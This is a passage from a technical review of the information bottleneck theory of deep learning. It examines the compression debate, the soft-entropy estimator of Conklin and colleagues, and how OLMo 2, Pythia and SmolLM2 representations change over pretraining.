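Their simplest example has one tanh neuron and four inputs. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 belongs to the other. Early in training, the four outputs move apart. If the inputs are equally likely and the outputs can always be told apart despite the noise, the output carries 2 bits. Then the outputs for the first class move towards −1 one after another. Once the noise makes two of them indistinguishable, 1.5 bits remain, and once all three have merged, 0.81 bits remain. Complexity falls because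 training clusters inputs of the same class.

In the 2017 network with added noise, complexity also rose as the representations spread out and fell as they clustered. In the original network without noise, the binned measure tracked this clustering too. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had observed a real change in the geometry of the representations and mistaken it for a loss of information. They also disagreed with Saxe and colleagues on one point, because they found that a small network with leaky ReLU, an activation function that never saturates, could compress by clustering.

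Binning works poorly in larger networks even as a measure of clustering. Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per neuron in an MNIST classifier, and nearly all of the 10,000 test images still had their own combination of bins in every layer. They found clustering only when they examined single neurons or measured the distances between representations. Simple binning is even less likely to give two inputs the same combination of bins in a language model, where each representation contains thousands of numbers.

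Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had anticipated part of this objection. In a section on "the crucial role of noise", they argue that information measures reveal little about deterministic functions unless some randomness is added. But Saxe and colleagues point out that the networks themselves use neither binning nor noise. A network can therefore use distinctions that the analyst's bins erase.

Lorenzen and colleagues answered this objection by training networks that computed with rounded values. Each neuron could take at most 256 values, so the information could be calculated exactly. The output layer showed both phases in every experiment. The last hidden layer also compressed in networks with tanh, but no hidden layer did in networks with ReLU. Networks with many neurons per layer lost no information even at this low precision. Compression can therefore be real when the network itself rounds its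 values, but the results support Saxe and colleagues on ReLU and give little reason to expect measurable loss in wide layers.

### Compression and generalisation

If compression causes generalisation, networks that compress more should do better on new examples. Saxe and colleagues found all four combinations:

| | Generalised well | Overfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | tanh network in the original set-up | tanh network trained on 30 percent of the data |
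| Did not compress | ReLU network; linear network | linear network in conditions that favour overfitting |

The linear networks have no activation function, and their mutual information can be calculated exactly once a fixed amount of noise is assumed. A bad estimator therefore can't explain their lack of compression.

Goldfeld and colleagues trained the noisy 2017 network with and without a weight constraint that prevents saturation. The unconstrained network compressed and reached 97 percent accuracy on test data, but its test loss began to rise at around epoch 3,200, while two of its layers were still compressing. The constrained network hardly compressed, but it reached 98 percent and its test loss didn't rise. Chelombiev and colleagues found a positive correlation between compression and generalisation, but only for the last layer.

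A network that generalises well should ignore irrelevant input, and these results are compatible with that. Saxe and colleagues tested this with a linear network that received 30 relevant inputs and 70 that were pure noise. Information about the noise inputs grew at first and then fell while the network was still fitting the data. The network's total information about the input rose anyway, because information about the relevant inputs increased by more than enough to offset the fall.

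Tishby's side also offered a mathematical argument. A 2019 manuscript by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on new examples and on its training data. The limit grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{2^{I(X;Z)}}{n}}$$

so removing one bit of complexity would help as much as doubling the training data, a consequence that *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019) also attributes to the theory.

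*How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) explains why the conjecture fails when the network learns its own code. An encoder could memorise the training images and output a single bit, which is the correct label for those images and always 0 for any other. Its complexity would be at most one bit and its training error zero, but it would have learned nothing about new images.

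Kawaguchi and colleagues prove a different limit. Leaving out smaller terms, it grows as

$$\sqrt{\frac{I(X;Z\mid Y) + I(\phi;S)}{n}}$$

Here φ is the trained encoder, the part of the network that computes Z, and S is the training set. The first term is the information Z contains about the input beyond what the label reveals. The second is the information the encoder contains about its training data, which is large for the memorising encoder. Input forgetting would reduce the first term and example forgetting the second, so under the theorem both could play a role in generalisation. The benefit of input forgetting is also smaller than conjectured. With a fixed encoder, the limit depends on roughly I(X;Z|Y) + 1, so going from 10 surplus bits to 9 helps about as much as 10 percent more data.

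In their experiments, Kawaguchi and colleagues often found that networks with less surplus information had smaller generalisation gaps, but they describe controlling this information as "not the only or necessary way" to generalise. The determinism problem also affects their theorem. If a network gives every input its own representation, I(X;Z|Y) equals H(X|Y) and training cannot reduce it, so any improvement in the limit must come from the second term.

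### What a study of language models would need

Recent work has not settled the dispute. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) accepts that the compression seen in tanh networks came from randomness added for the measurement. It proposes a modified version of the bottleneck and reports clear compression phases in cases where the standard version shows none. The modified version may describe learning better, but it is a different quantity and does not vindicate the 2017 measurements. Fedzechkina and colleagues note a further reason to doubt the claim for language models. Transformers have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, and these tend to inhibit compression.

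A study of language models can avoid the determinism objection by measuring complexity at a stated resolution and claiming only that differences smaller than that resolution have disappeared. The resolution has to stay the same across checkpoints, and the fall in complexity should appear over a range of resolutions. The study also has to separate clustering from the numbers simply growing larger, which alone produced a rise and fall in the single tanh neuron. Conklin and colleagues remove this effect by scaling every representation to the same length before measuring it, but they still have to choose a resolution.

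The resolution should also reflect how much detail the model uses. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that one can check this by adding noise of the same size inside the network and seeing whether its predictions get worse. If they do, the model is using detail that the measurement ignores. Otherwise, the finer detail is probably unimportant for those predictions, though someone with the exact numbers might still recover the input from it.

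Researchers can't tell from total complexity alone whether a model discards irrelevant information. In the experiment with noise inputs, irrelevant information fell while the total rose. When the total fell in the 2017 networks trained on little data, some of the lost information was about the label. To find out what a language model discards, researchers would need to choose details of the text, some useful for prediction and some not, and track each separately through training.

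To test the link between compression and generalisation, researchers need to vary the amount of compression while keeping the data, model size and training time the same. A correlation across finished models can't rule out that better training produces both compression and good results. The experiment would also need several runs with different random starting weights, given how much compression varied between such runs in Chelombiev and colleagues' work. Using small models would make this affordable, but Conklin and colleagues report that models with fewer than 7 billion weights struggle to compress late in training.

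## How information is measured in a large model

The exact vectors in a network almost never repeat, so any estimate of I(X;Z) has to treat some of them as equal. Conklin and colleagues avoid differential entropy, a formula for continuous quantities, because it can be negative and changes when the vectors are rescaled. Instead, they use a coarser description that compares each representation with 100 fixed directions.

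### Why earlier methods do not scale

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted the output of every neuron into bins. As Conklin and colleagues describe it, this method needs a slot in memory for every bin of every number. The 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 has 64 layers, each with 5,120 numbers per token, so a 512-token passage produces about 168 million numbers. With 50 bins per number, the method needs 8.4 billion slots. At two bytes per slot, that is about 17 gigabytes for one passage.

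A program could save most of this memory by storing only the number of the occupied bin, but the method would still fail. Almost every token in the sample would have its own combination of bins, as with Goldfeld and colleagues' test images, so the estimate of I(X;Z) would equal the entropy of the tokens regardless of what the model had learned.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) studied a transformer with 6 layers, each producing vectors of 512 numbers. According to Conklin and colleagues, the 2019 study also found binning impractical and used k-means clustering instead. This method places a chosen number of centres among the vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its group and reassigns the vectors, repeating these two steps until the groups stop changing. The final groups serve as the bins.

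Clustering needs far less memory, but the program has to find the cluster centres before it can assign representations to them. The 32-billion-weight model would require 9,600 separate clusterings, one for each of 64 layers at each of 150 checkpoints. The researchers would also have to run the text through each checkpoint twice, unless they stored all the representations from the first pass.

### The soft-entropy estimator

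In his University of Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings*, Conklin (2025) proposed soft entropy, a method that takes less computation. It fixes the reference points in advance, so one pass through the text is enough.

The program first scales each representation to length 1, so the representations all lie on a sphere and differ only in direction. It also draws m reference directions at random from the same sphere (m = 100 in the language-model study) by generating vectors of independent, normally distributed numbers and scaling them to length 1.

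Next, the program takes the cosine of the angle between each representation and each reference direction. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A function called softmax turns the 100 cosines into 100 positive weights that add up to 1:

$$q_i(z) = \frac{\exp(\cos(z,w_i)/\varepsilon)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp(\cos(z,w_j)/\varepsilon)}$$

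Here wᵢ is a reference direction and ε is the temperature, which controls how strongly the weights favour the nearest directions. Ordinary binning would give all the weight to one direction, so two nearly identical vectors on either side of a boundary would fall into different bins. Softmax gives them nearly identical weights.

The program then averages the weights over all tokens in the sample. The result, written q̂, describes how the layer's representations spread over the 100 directions. Its entropy, divided by the largest possible value, is

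$$\mathcal{H}(Z) = -\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \hat q_i \log \hat q_i$$

This figure is near 1 if the representations spread evenly over the directions and lower if they cluster. Averaging it over all layers gives one number for the model.

The calculation takes little compute beyond what is needed to run the model. Conklin and colleagues needed between 10 minutes on two H100 processors and 70 minutes on eight to measure a model, depending on its size. They report a total of about 3,600 processor-hours for the study.

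### Setting the temperature

In a space with many dimensions, almost all pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between a representation and a random direction is typically about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. For the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, which has 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.016. At a temperature of 1, softmax would turn cosines this small into nearly equal weights, and every representation would look the same. The problem grows with d, so a fixed temperature would make wide models appear more evenly spread than narrow ones.

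The thesis used a fixed temperature of 0.01, with 50 reference directions. Conklin and colleagues instead calculate a temperature for each width of model. They consider the extreme case in which all representations point the same way. Softening that single point at temperature ε produces a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart on a sphere of the bell curve. In high dimensions, its Kullback-Leibler divergence from an even spread is about 1/(2dε²). The largest divergence that m reference directions can record is log m. Setting the two equal gives

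$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2d\log m}}$$

with natural logarithms. The study uses a slightly more exact version of this formula. For d = 4,096 and m = 100, the temperature is about 0.005. Dividing the cosines by it gives scores with a standard deviation of √(2 log m), or about 3, whatever the width of the model. Each representation then gives most of its weight to a handful of reference directions.

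### From directions to information

To get from entropy to mutual information, the program attaches labels to the tokens. It takes all the representations with a given label x, averages their weights, and computes the entropy of that average, H(Z|X=x). Complexity is the overall entropy minus the average entropy within labels, with common labels counting for more:

$$I(X;Z) = \mathcal{H}(Z) - \sum_x p(x)\,\mathcal{H}(Z\mid X=x)$$

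If the vectors for every occurrence of a token point in much the same direction, and the vectors for different tokens point in different directions, the entropy within labels is low and complexity is high. Expressivity uses the same formula, with labels taken from the text that follows.

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. In the earlier toy language, "car" follows "red" or "blue", "home" follows "walk" or "run", and the four first words are equally likely. Suppose a model represents "red" and "blue" by vectors at 0°, "walk" by a vector at 120° and "run" by a vector at 240°. Three reference directions are at the same angles, and the temperature is 0.5. The cosines between "red" and the reference directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Dividing them by the temperature gives scores of 2, −1 and −1, which a softmax converts to weights of 0.909, 0.045 and 0.045.

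| Representations | Weight on 0° | Weight on 120° | Weight on 240° | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" or "blue" | 0.909 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.334 |
| "walk" | 0.045 | 0.909 | 0.045 | 0.334 |
| "run" | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.909 | 0.334 |
| "walk" and "run", averaged | 0.045 | 0.477 | 0.477 | 0.770 |
| All four words, averaged | 0.477 | 0.261 | 0.261 | 0.960 |

Each word has an entropy of 0.334, so complexity is 0.960 − 0.334 = 0.626. For expressivity, the labels are "car", with an entropy of 0.334, and "home", which covers both verbs and has an entropy of 0.770. Their average entropy is 0.552, so expressivity is 0.960 − 0.552 = 0.408.

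The optimality ratio, expressivity divided by complexity, is 0.65 because the model separates "walk" from "run", which doesn't help predict the next word. If "run" also moved to 120°, complexity would fall to 0.436, expressivity would also be 0.436, and the ratio would reach 1. Both quantities are divided by log m, so it cancels in the ratio.

### Back-off and the choice of output

A language model's input is the whole passage up to the current token. Most long passages occur only once, so there is no group of representations to average. Conklin and colleagues therefore label each representation with only the last one, two, three or four tokens. They call this back-off, after a technique in older language models that shortened the context when a longer one was missing from the data, but they keep a separate estimate for each length.

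If each word in "they sat on the river bank until dusk fell and then left" is a token, the representation of "bank" has the input labels "bank", "river bank" and "the river bank" at the one-, two- and three-token levels. The corresponding output labels are "until", "until dusk" and "until dusk fell". At every level, the estimate concerns the representation of the single token "bank". Most of the published results use one-token labels.

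Although the model predicts the next token when it writes, Conklin and colleagues justify using longer output labels by how training works. During pretraining, the model receives the correct passage and predicts every token in it at once. A token's representation cannot draw on later tokens, but it helps the model predict them. Errors in predicting "dusk" or "fell" therefore also adjust how the model represents "bank". This reasoning does not apply to the last layer, whose output for "bank" is used only to predict "until".

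Researchers can also use the longer labels to divide the information by context length. Two-token complexity includes one-token complexity, so subtracting the one-token figure from the two-token figure gives the information that the previous token adds. Dividing each such difference by the total entropy gives its share. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the unexplained remainder probably reflects finer distinctions from the rest of the passage.

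Some of the remainder comes from the softmax. In the two-dimensional case, the word completely determines the vector, yet 0.334 of the 0.960 (35 percent) remains unexplained. By a rough calculation, with 100 directions at the study's temperature, a single representation has an entropy of about 0.4 on the normalised scale. That amount would remain even if the labels captured the whole context.

### What the estimator leaves out

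The softmax weights for each token can be read as the probabilities of picking each reference direction in a single random draw. The soft-entropy estimate is exactly the mutual information between the label and the direction picked. Since the pick depends only on the representation, it cannot hold more information about the text than the representation does. Apart from sampling error, the estimate is therefore a lower bound on the information the representation holds about the label. In the two-dimensional case, the exact vectors hold 1.5 bits about the first word, and the estimate, converted to bits, is 0.99.

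The gap can be much larger. If "walk" pointed to 120° and "run" to 125°, the exact vectors would always distinguish them, providing 1 bit of information when the two words are equally likely, but the estimate would be about 0.0004 bits. The missing detail matters if later layers use it, and they may well do so because they compute with the full vectors, not the 100 weights.

With 100 directions, the estimate also cannot exceed log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Identifying one of 100,000 equally likely tokens takes about 17 bits, so the estimate would fall short even if the representation fully identified the token. Information about the token and information about its context must share this capped scale. If a model starts to represent "bank" differently after "river" than after "savings", the entropy within the label "bank" rises. Unless the overall entropy rises as much, one-token complexity falls,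 even though the model may have added context without discarding the token.

Scaling every vector to the same length prevents growing activity from being mistaken for a change in information, but it also removes whatever the length encodes. Conklin and colleagues note that cosine measures are standard in language research, and cite work suggesting that vector length mainly encodes a token's frequency. This defence is weaker than it appears, because frequency is also information about the token.

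Shifting all the vectors by the same amount causes a greater problem. The four toy words have vectors of length 1. If 5 is added to the first coordinate of each, the distances between the words and the exact information stay the same. But all the vectors now point within 22° of one another, and estimated complexity drops from 0.626 to 0.002. Conklin's thesis relates soft entropy to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's representations to lie in a narrow cone. A fall in complexity could therefore mean that the cone has narrowed. Subtracting the average vector before measuring would show how much of the fall comes from such a shift.

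In the thesis, Conklin tested the estimator on samples from 1,000 random normal distributions, whose differential entropy has an exact formula, and converted the estimates to the same scale. Soft entropy was more accurate than binning, and more accurate than either binning or clustering when only 100 samples were available. It was slightly less accurate than clustering in higher dimensions.

The thesis does not establish that the estimator converges to a distribution's true entropy, although Conklin and colleagues cite it as having shown this. Conklin calls the test a "sanity check" and notes that the conversion can add its own errors. The test distributions had between 16 and 256 dimensions, compared with 4,096 in the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2. Each was a single bell-shaped cloud, while he expects real representations to resemble mixtures of several. The test also concerned entropy itself,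 whereas the claims about language models rest on small differences between entropies.

### Sample size and rare labels

The main estimates use 10,000 samples from C4, a large collection of web text, with at most 512 tokens from each, or 5.12 million tokens in total. Conklin and colleagues use the same text for every model and checkpoint so that comparisons are fair even if the absolute values are off. They do not claim to measure the entropy of everything a model could represent. They report that estimates for labels of one, two and three tokens begin to settle by 5,000 samples. Four-token labels are too rare for reliable estimates, and the study includes them mainly for reference.

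Rare labels add noise, and they can also distort the optimality ratio. Suppose every label in the sample occurred exactly once. The entropy within a label would then be the entropy of one representation's softmax weights. The average over the sample would be the same for input labels and output labels, because both averages would cover the same representations. Complexity would therefore equal expressivity, and the optimality ratio would be exactly 1, even for a network with random weights.

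Four-token labels are closer to this extreme than shorter ones, so some of their apparent optimality probably comes from the sample. The same is true to a lesser extent of three-token labels. The estimate settles by 5,000 samples, but this does not rule out the effect, because an estimate can level off while many labels are still rare. Measuring an untrained model with the same labels would show how high the ratio is before any learning.

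Conklin and colleagues checked whether their main pattern depended on the settings. For the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, they halved the number of reference directions to 50. Mutual information was slightly higher, but the path through training kept its shape. They also replaced C4 with Tulu, a dataset used in post-training, and with MMLU, a set of exam questions. Both gave higher values than C4 and the same two phases. For all three sizes of OLMo 2, they also counted every label equally instead of by frequency. The two phases remained, so a few very common tokens are not their only cause.

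These checks make it unlikely that the pattern is an accident of one dataset or one number of directions. They are weaker tests of resolution, because halving the number of directions changes the calibrated temperature by only about 8 percent, and every check discards vector length and keeps the common shift. A stronger test would vary the temperature widely, or use clustering on only a few checkpoints to keep the computation manageable.

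### The straight-line bound

Conklin and colleagues use the diagonal line I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z) in place of the true bound mainly because the true bound is hard to compute. Computing it means finding the best possible encoder for natural language, which they say ordinarily requires a large language model. They tried the iterative method on token frequencies from 300,000 C4 sentences, and it worked for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens but began to fail beyond that. Where it worked, it reached the expected end of the curve, the saturation point at which a code holds everything the input reveals about the output.

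They then assume that the bound follows the straight line until it saturates. For the largest vocabulary they could handle, it saturated at a normalised I(X;Y) of 0.7, out of a maximum of 1. The highest one-token complexity of any finished open model was 0.15, so by this argument all the models lie on the sloping part of the bound, far below saturation.

The two figures may not share a scale. The complexity of 0.15 is a fraction of log₂ 100 bits, which makes it about 1 bit. The paper does not state the maximum behind the 0.7. If it is the 15.6 bits needed to pick one of 50,000 tokens, saturation lies at about 11 bits. The gap would then be wider, but 11 bits is above the estimator's maximum, so the models would fall below saturation partly because of how complexity is measured.

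Even if the saturation point is correct, the true bound can lie below the straight line from the start when the next word is uncertain, as it does in the noisy four-word example. Conklin and colleagues could compare the line with the true bound for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens by computing the bound at complexities near 1 bit. Until someone does this, a ratio below 1 does not show how much of the shortfall a better code could remove.

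Back-off also causes another weakness in the line. With one-token labels, X is the current token, but Z also depends on all the tokens before it. The data-processing inequality does not apply here, so expressivity can exceed complexity.

Suppose a sample contains only the representations of "of" in two equally common phrases, "Bank of England" and "States of America". X is always "of", so I(X;Z) is 0. The representation can still encode the word before "of", which predicts the country, so I(Y;Z) can be 1 bit. This point is above the line, which the bound should rule out. Two-token labels fix this example because X then includes "Bank" or "States", but a name from three sentences earlier can cause the same problem. The bound is guaranteed only if the labels cover the whole preceding text.

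In ordinary text, the current token varies and carries much information, so an average may still stay below the bound. Some four-token estimates for finished models do appear to cross it. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to noise from sparse labels in models that are already close to the bound. That is plausible, but information from earlier tokens could also contribute.

With one-token labels, a model can also approach the line by using earlier tokens better, which raises expressivity without requiring the model to discard information about the current token. A rising ratio during pretraining is therefore ambiguous unless complexity and expressivity are reported separately.

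## How language models move over pretraining

### The path of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2

Conklin and colleagues plotted the published checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 on the information plane, using one-token labels. Early in training, complexity and expressivity rise together as the model learns to represent different tokens differently and uses those differences to predict. Complexity then falls while expressivity stays about the same, so the points move left towards the diagonal line that marks the bound. The whole path looks like a 7 drawn from the bottom up, and the second phase takes up most of pretraining.

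The turn comes at about the point where the loss begins to flatten. Conklin and colleagues computed the model's loss on 10,000 samples of C4, which stands in for its training text, and plotted it against the optimality ratio. The loss drops steeply at first, and the ratio starts rising towards 1 as the loss levels off. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported the same order of events in 2017, but their networks went through a small training set thousands of times until the error stopped falling. A language model is often trained on each text only once, and its loss never quite stops falling, so it has no clear stopping point to compare with the turn.

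The loss measures the uncertainty about the next token that the model has not removed, so when the loss flattens, expressivity levels off largely by definition. The fall in complexity is a separate finding, because the loss does not require it. Conklin and colleagues did not examine the gradients, so their result does not show whether the random drift that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed is related to the fall in complexity.

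### Longer labels

The path also has two phases when the labels cover two, three or four tokens, and it ends closer to the line with longer labels. But in the second phase, expressivity now falls along with complexity instead of being maintained. Conklin and colleagues describe this change for three- and four-token labels in particular.

They suggest that this happens because a language model's inputs and outputs come from the same source. In image classification, the input is a picture and the output is a category, so a network can drop detail about one and keep the other. In text, any stretch of words is an output at one moment and an input the next. Single words still differ in what comes before and after them. An adjective, for example, usually follows a determiner such as "the" and precedes a noun. This difference is harder to find for phrases and sentences, so they argue that a model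 can hardly compress the preceding text without also compressing the following text.

This effect depends on how much of the detail in the preceding text helps to predict the following text. A shared source and the same overall statistics don't determine that amount. In the earlier four-word language, where nouns and verbs alternate, the current word and the next word have exactly the same distribution, but a code that keeps only the current word's part of speech loses one bit of information about that word and none about the next.

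Another possible explanation is the way the estimator works. Rare labels push complexity and expressivity towards the same value, so anything that makes the representations less spread out, such as a shift of all the vectors in one direction, lowers both.

Another reason for caution is that the loss keeps falling during the second phase, so the model's next-token predictions are still improving while its measured expressivity about the next few tokens declines. Both could be true, since the estimate averages over all layers and includes tokens beyond the next one. But the measured decline may also reflect a drop in what 100 reference directions can capture, without the model losing anything it needs.

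### Larger and smaller models

The 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 follows the same two phases as the 7-billion-weight model. The 1-billion-weight model completes the first phase, then oscillates and moves slowly away from the line. This comparison uses three-token labels. Conklin and colleagues conclude from it that models below 7 billion weights have difficulty compressing late in training, and that data of a given complexity may require a minimum number of weights.

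They also measured two other families with published checkpoints. One is SmolLM2, a family of small models from Hugging Face. Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025), in *SmolLM2*, report that they deliberately trained the 1.7-billion-weight version for far longer than its size would normally warrant, on 11 trillion tokens, or about two passes through their data. This model expands and then compresses somewhat, but does not approach the line as the larger OLMo 2 models do. Two smaller versions show little compression, although their first published checkpoints come late in training, so part of the path may be missing.

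The Pythia models were designed for research, and all of them were trained on the same 299.9 billion tokens with the same batch size. The model with 1.4 billion weights follows the two-phase path, but the model with 6.9 billion weights is still expanding late in training, which Conklin and colleagues take as a sign that its training was too short.

Dividing the training tokens by the number of weights puts the six runs in this order:

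| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per weight | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11 trillion | 6,500 | Some compression, does not approach the line |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 trillion | 4,000 | Oscillates, moves away from the line |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.90 trillion | 560 | Compresses |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.30 trillion | 210 | Compresses |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6.06 trillion | 190 | Compresses |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.30 trillion | 43 | Not reached, still expanding |

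The ratios use the rounded sizes in the models' names. For OLMo 2, they exclude mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data that follows the main run. Including it would raise the ratio to about 580 tokens per weight for the 7-billion-weight model and about 210 for the 32-billion-weight model.

### A threshold near 7 billion weights?

Size alone does not explain which of these models compress, since Pythia 1.4B does and Pythia 6.9B does not. These two models are the fairest comparison of sizes in the set because they were trained with the same amount of data, batch size and number of steps. Even within OLMo 2, the evidence for a threshold at 7 billion weights is weak. No model between 1 and 7 billion weights was measured in that family, so a threshold, if there is one, could lie anywhere in that range.

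The ratio of training tokens to weights does separate the models. Those with a few hundred tokens per weight compress, the one with 43 has not started to, and those with thousands do not settle near the line. Conklin and colleagues lean towards this explanation for Pythia, suggesting that the 1.4-billion-weight model compresses better than the smallest OLMo 2 because it had much less data to compress. Bhatia's account of the interview mentions both a drop in performance below about 7 billion weights and a need for data and capacity to match. If size alone matters, a 1-billion-weight model should fail to compress however little data it sees. If the ratio matters, it should succeed on a few hundred billion tokens, and a 7-billion-weight model should fail on 28 trillion.

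However, the pattern in the table was identified after the fact, from only six runs. If the three outcomes (one run still expanding, three compressing and two failing to settle) were assigned to the six models at random, each outcome would form an unbroken block in 6 of the 60 possible arrangements, or one time in ten. The outcomes are also verbal descriptions of curves, and two of them are debatable. SmolLM2 1.7B does compress to some extent, and counting it among the compressing runs would break the pattern. The smallest OLMo 2 is also ambiguous, because Conklin and colleagues described a two-phase pattern in all three sizes when they repeated the analysis with every label counted equally.

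Other differences between the runs could matter as much as the ratio. According to Walsh and colleagues, OLMo 2 used batches of 512 sequences for the 1-billion-weight model, 1,024 for the 7-billion-weight one and 2,048 for the largest. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of such choices by training 108 small models in the OLMo style, with 4 to 75 million weights. They measured the effective rank of the output matrix, which turns the last layer's vectors into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Effective rank measures how many directions a set of vectors uses. Larger batches consistently raised it, and so did stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small. The effect of batch size was weaker in their larger models, and effective rank is not the same as complexity, but the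 result shows that differences between models of different sizes can come partly from their training settings.

Differences between model families can matter too. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-weight OLMo model to match a Pythia model of the same size, except for one detail of how each layer combines its operations. Late in training, the Pythia model's loss got worse and the effective rank of its output matrix fell sharply. The OLMo model showed neither change. Putting Pythia and OLMo 2 in one table assumes that such differences don't matter for compression, which nobody has checked.

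Some independent evidence suggests that the smallest OLMo 2 model had more data than it could use. Walsh and colleagues had difficulty improving it further by training on more tokens, and suspected that it lacked capacity. After the main stage of pretraining, it still scored close to chance on multiple-choice tests. Mid-training then improved its results by 37.0 percent, compared with 18.7 percent for the 7-billion-weight model and 12.3 percent for the largest. But some of its trouble may have been with the format of the tests. Walsh and colleagues also suggest that very small models may need examples of the test tasks during pretraining, and after the same post-training as the larger models, it became competitive with others of its size.

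The two predictions can be tested with little compute on a second 1-billion-weight OLMo 2, described in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025). It has the same architecture and starting weights as the first, and it was trained on the same batches of text, apart from some text inserted for experiments. Its training stopped after 210 billion tokens, or 210 tokens per weight, the same ratio as Pythia 1.4B. The run took 15 days on eight processors. If the ratio of data to size determines the path, this model's path should turn and approach the line.

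The long runs allow a rougher version of the same test. After about 300 billion tokens, the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 had seen 43 tokens per weight, the ratio at which Pythia 6.9B stopped training. If OLMo 2's path had already turned by then, the ratio cannot fully explain why Pythia kept expanding. Conklin and colleagues show training progress by colour in their plots and give no token count for the turn.

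### Where finished models end up

Most developers publish only the finished model. Conklin and colleagues measured 75 finished models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and found that they cluster near the line and close to one another. They conclude that the models have converged on a similar information structure, and that compression is a property of deep-learning models in general, not just of a single training run.

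Being near this line is only weak evidence that a model compresses close to optimally. The diagonal is looser than the true bound, and rare labels push points towards it whatever the model has learned. Also, one-token complexity is at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and expressivity is never negative, so no finished model could lie more than 0.15 below the line. A model with a complexity of 0.15 and an expressivity of 0.10 would look very close to the line on a full-sized plot, even though a third of its complexity would have no matching expressivity. The optimality ratio, here 0.67, is more informative than the distance.

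Models in the same region of the plane can still have different structures, because each model is reduced to two numbers and different codes can have the same two. For example, one model might discard capital letters and keep the spacing between paragraphs, while another does the reverse. If the discarded details are worth the same number of bits and don't help prediction, the two models occupy the same point. Conklin and colleagues write that each model "compresses differently".

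End points also don't show how a model got there. A model whose training stopped in the first phase would appear in the same plot as one that had gone through both. The 75 models do show that systems trained by different companies give similar readings on the same web text, although many of the models are variants within a few families and all had learned to predict much the same kind of text.

### The falling learning rate

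During pretraining, developers usually lower the learning rate gradually, which reduces how far each training step moves the weights. If a lower rate by itself made representations less varied, the second phase could be a by-product of this schedule. Conklin and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

For OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues raised the rate from zero to its peak over the first 2,000 steps, about 8 billion tokens for the 7-billion-weight model. It then followed a cosine curve designed to reach 10 percent of the peak after T = 5 trillion tokens. Leaving out the short warm-up, the rate after t tokens is

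$$\frac{\eta(t)}{\eta_{\max}} = 0.1 + 0.45\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

By this formula, the learning rate was still at 98 percent of its peak after 500 billion tokens and 91 percent after a trillion. It fell to 70 percent by the middle of the run and about 20 percent by the end of pretraining at 3.9 trillion. Since compression takes up most of the run, the turn to compression must come before the middle. If it comes within the first few hundred billion tokens, the learning rate had barely fallen by then, so its decay is unlikely to have triggered the turn. The decay could still drive the slow compression afterwards, most of which happens while the rate is falling.

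A falling learning rate is not enough for compression. The 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 had the same schedule, with a somewhat higher peak, and did not settle near the line. A falling rate may not be necessary either. Ben Allal and colleagues trained SmolLM2 1.7B at a constant rate after warm-up and lowered it only in the last tenth of training. If the model's partial compression began before then, it began without a falling rate. But they also changed the mix of training text several times, which could have had its own effect.

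Experiments that deliberately varied the learning rate used other measurements, such as rank. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports that higher learning rates gave representations of higher rank in models with fewer than a billion weights. A falling rate might then reduce the number of directions in use, which could look like compression. Kulkarni and colleagues found a similar tendency when they varied how far the rate falls. Models whose rate ended at 10 percent of its peak had a higher effective rank in the output matrix, and a worse loss, than those whose rate ended at 0 or 1 percent. But the differences were small, and the last layer's representations changed little across all their training settings. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) also reports that effective rank goes through three phases of its own during pretraining, so it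 can't stand in for complexity.

No published study appears to have separated the effect of the learning rate from that of the stage of training on the information plane, but a method for doing so exists. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) took checkpoints of an earlier 7-billion-weight OLMo after 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and continued training all three at the same constant rate. Later checkpoints were still no better at learning new facts, so the falling rate does not explain their lack of improvement. Applying the same procedure to a checkpoint from just before the turn would show whether complexity falls when the rate does not. Suitable models may already exist, since *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares models of 1 and 8 billion weights pretrained with and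 without the decay. One of its 1-billion-weight set-ups was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or 2,000 per weight, which falls in the wide gap in the table between the models that compress and those that do not.

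## What other measurements of the same training runs show

Because the OLMo 2 and Pythia checkpoints are public, other researchers have studied the same training runs with different methods. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues) tracks how many directions the representations use, and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tracks individual features of the text. Both studies compare late training to compression, but neither measures how much information about the input remains. For some models, their results conflict with those from the information plane.

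### Effective rank and the decay exponent

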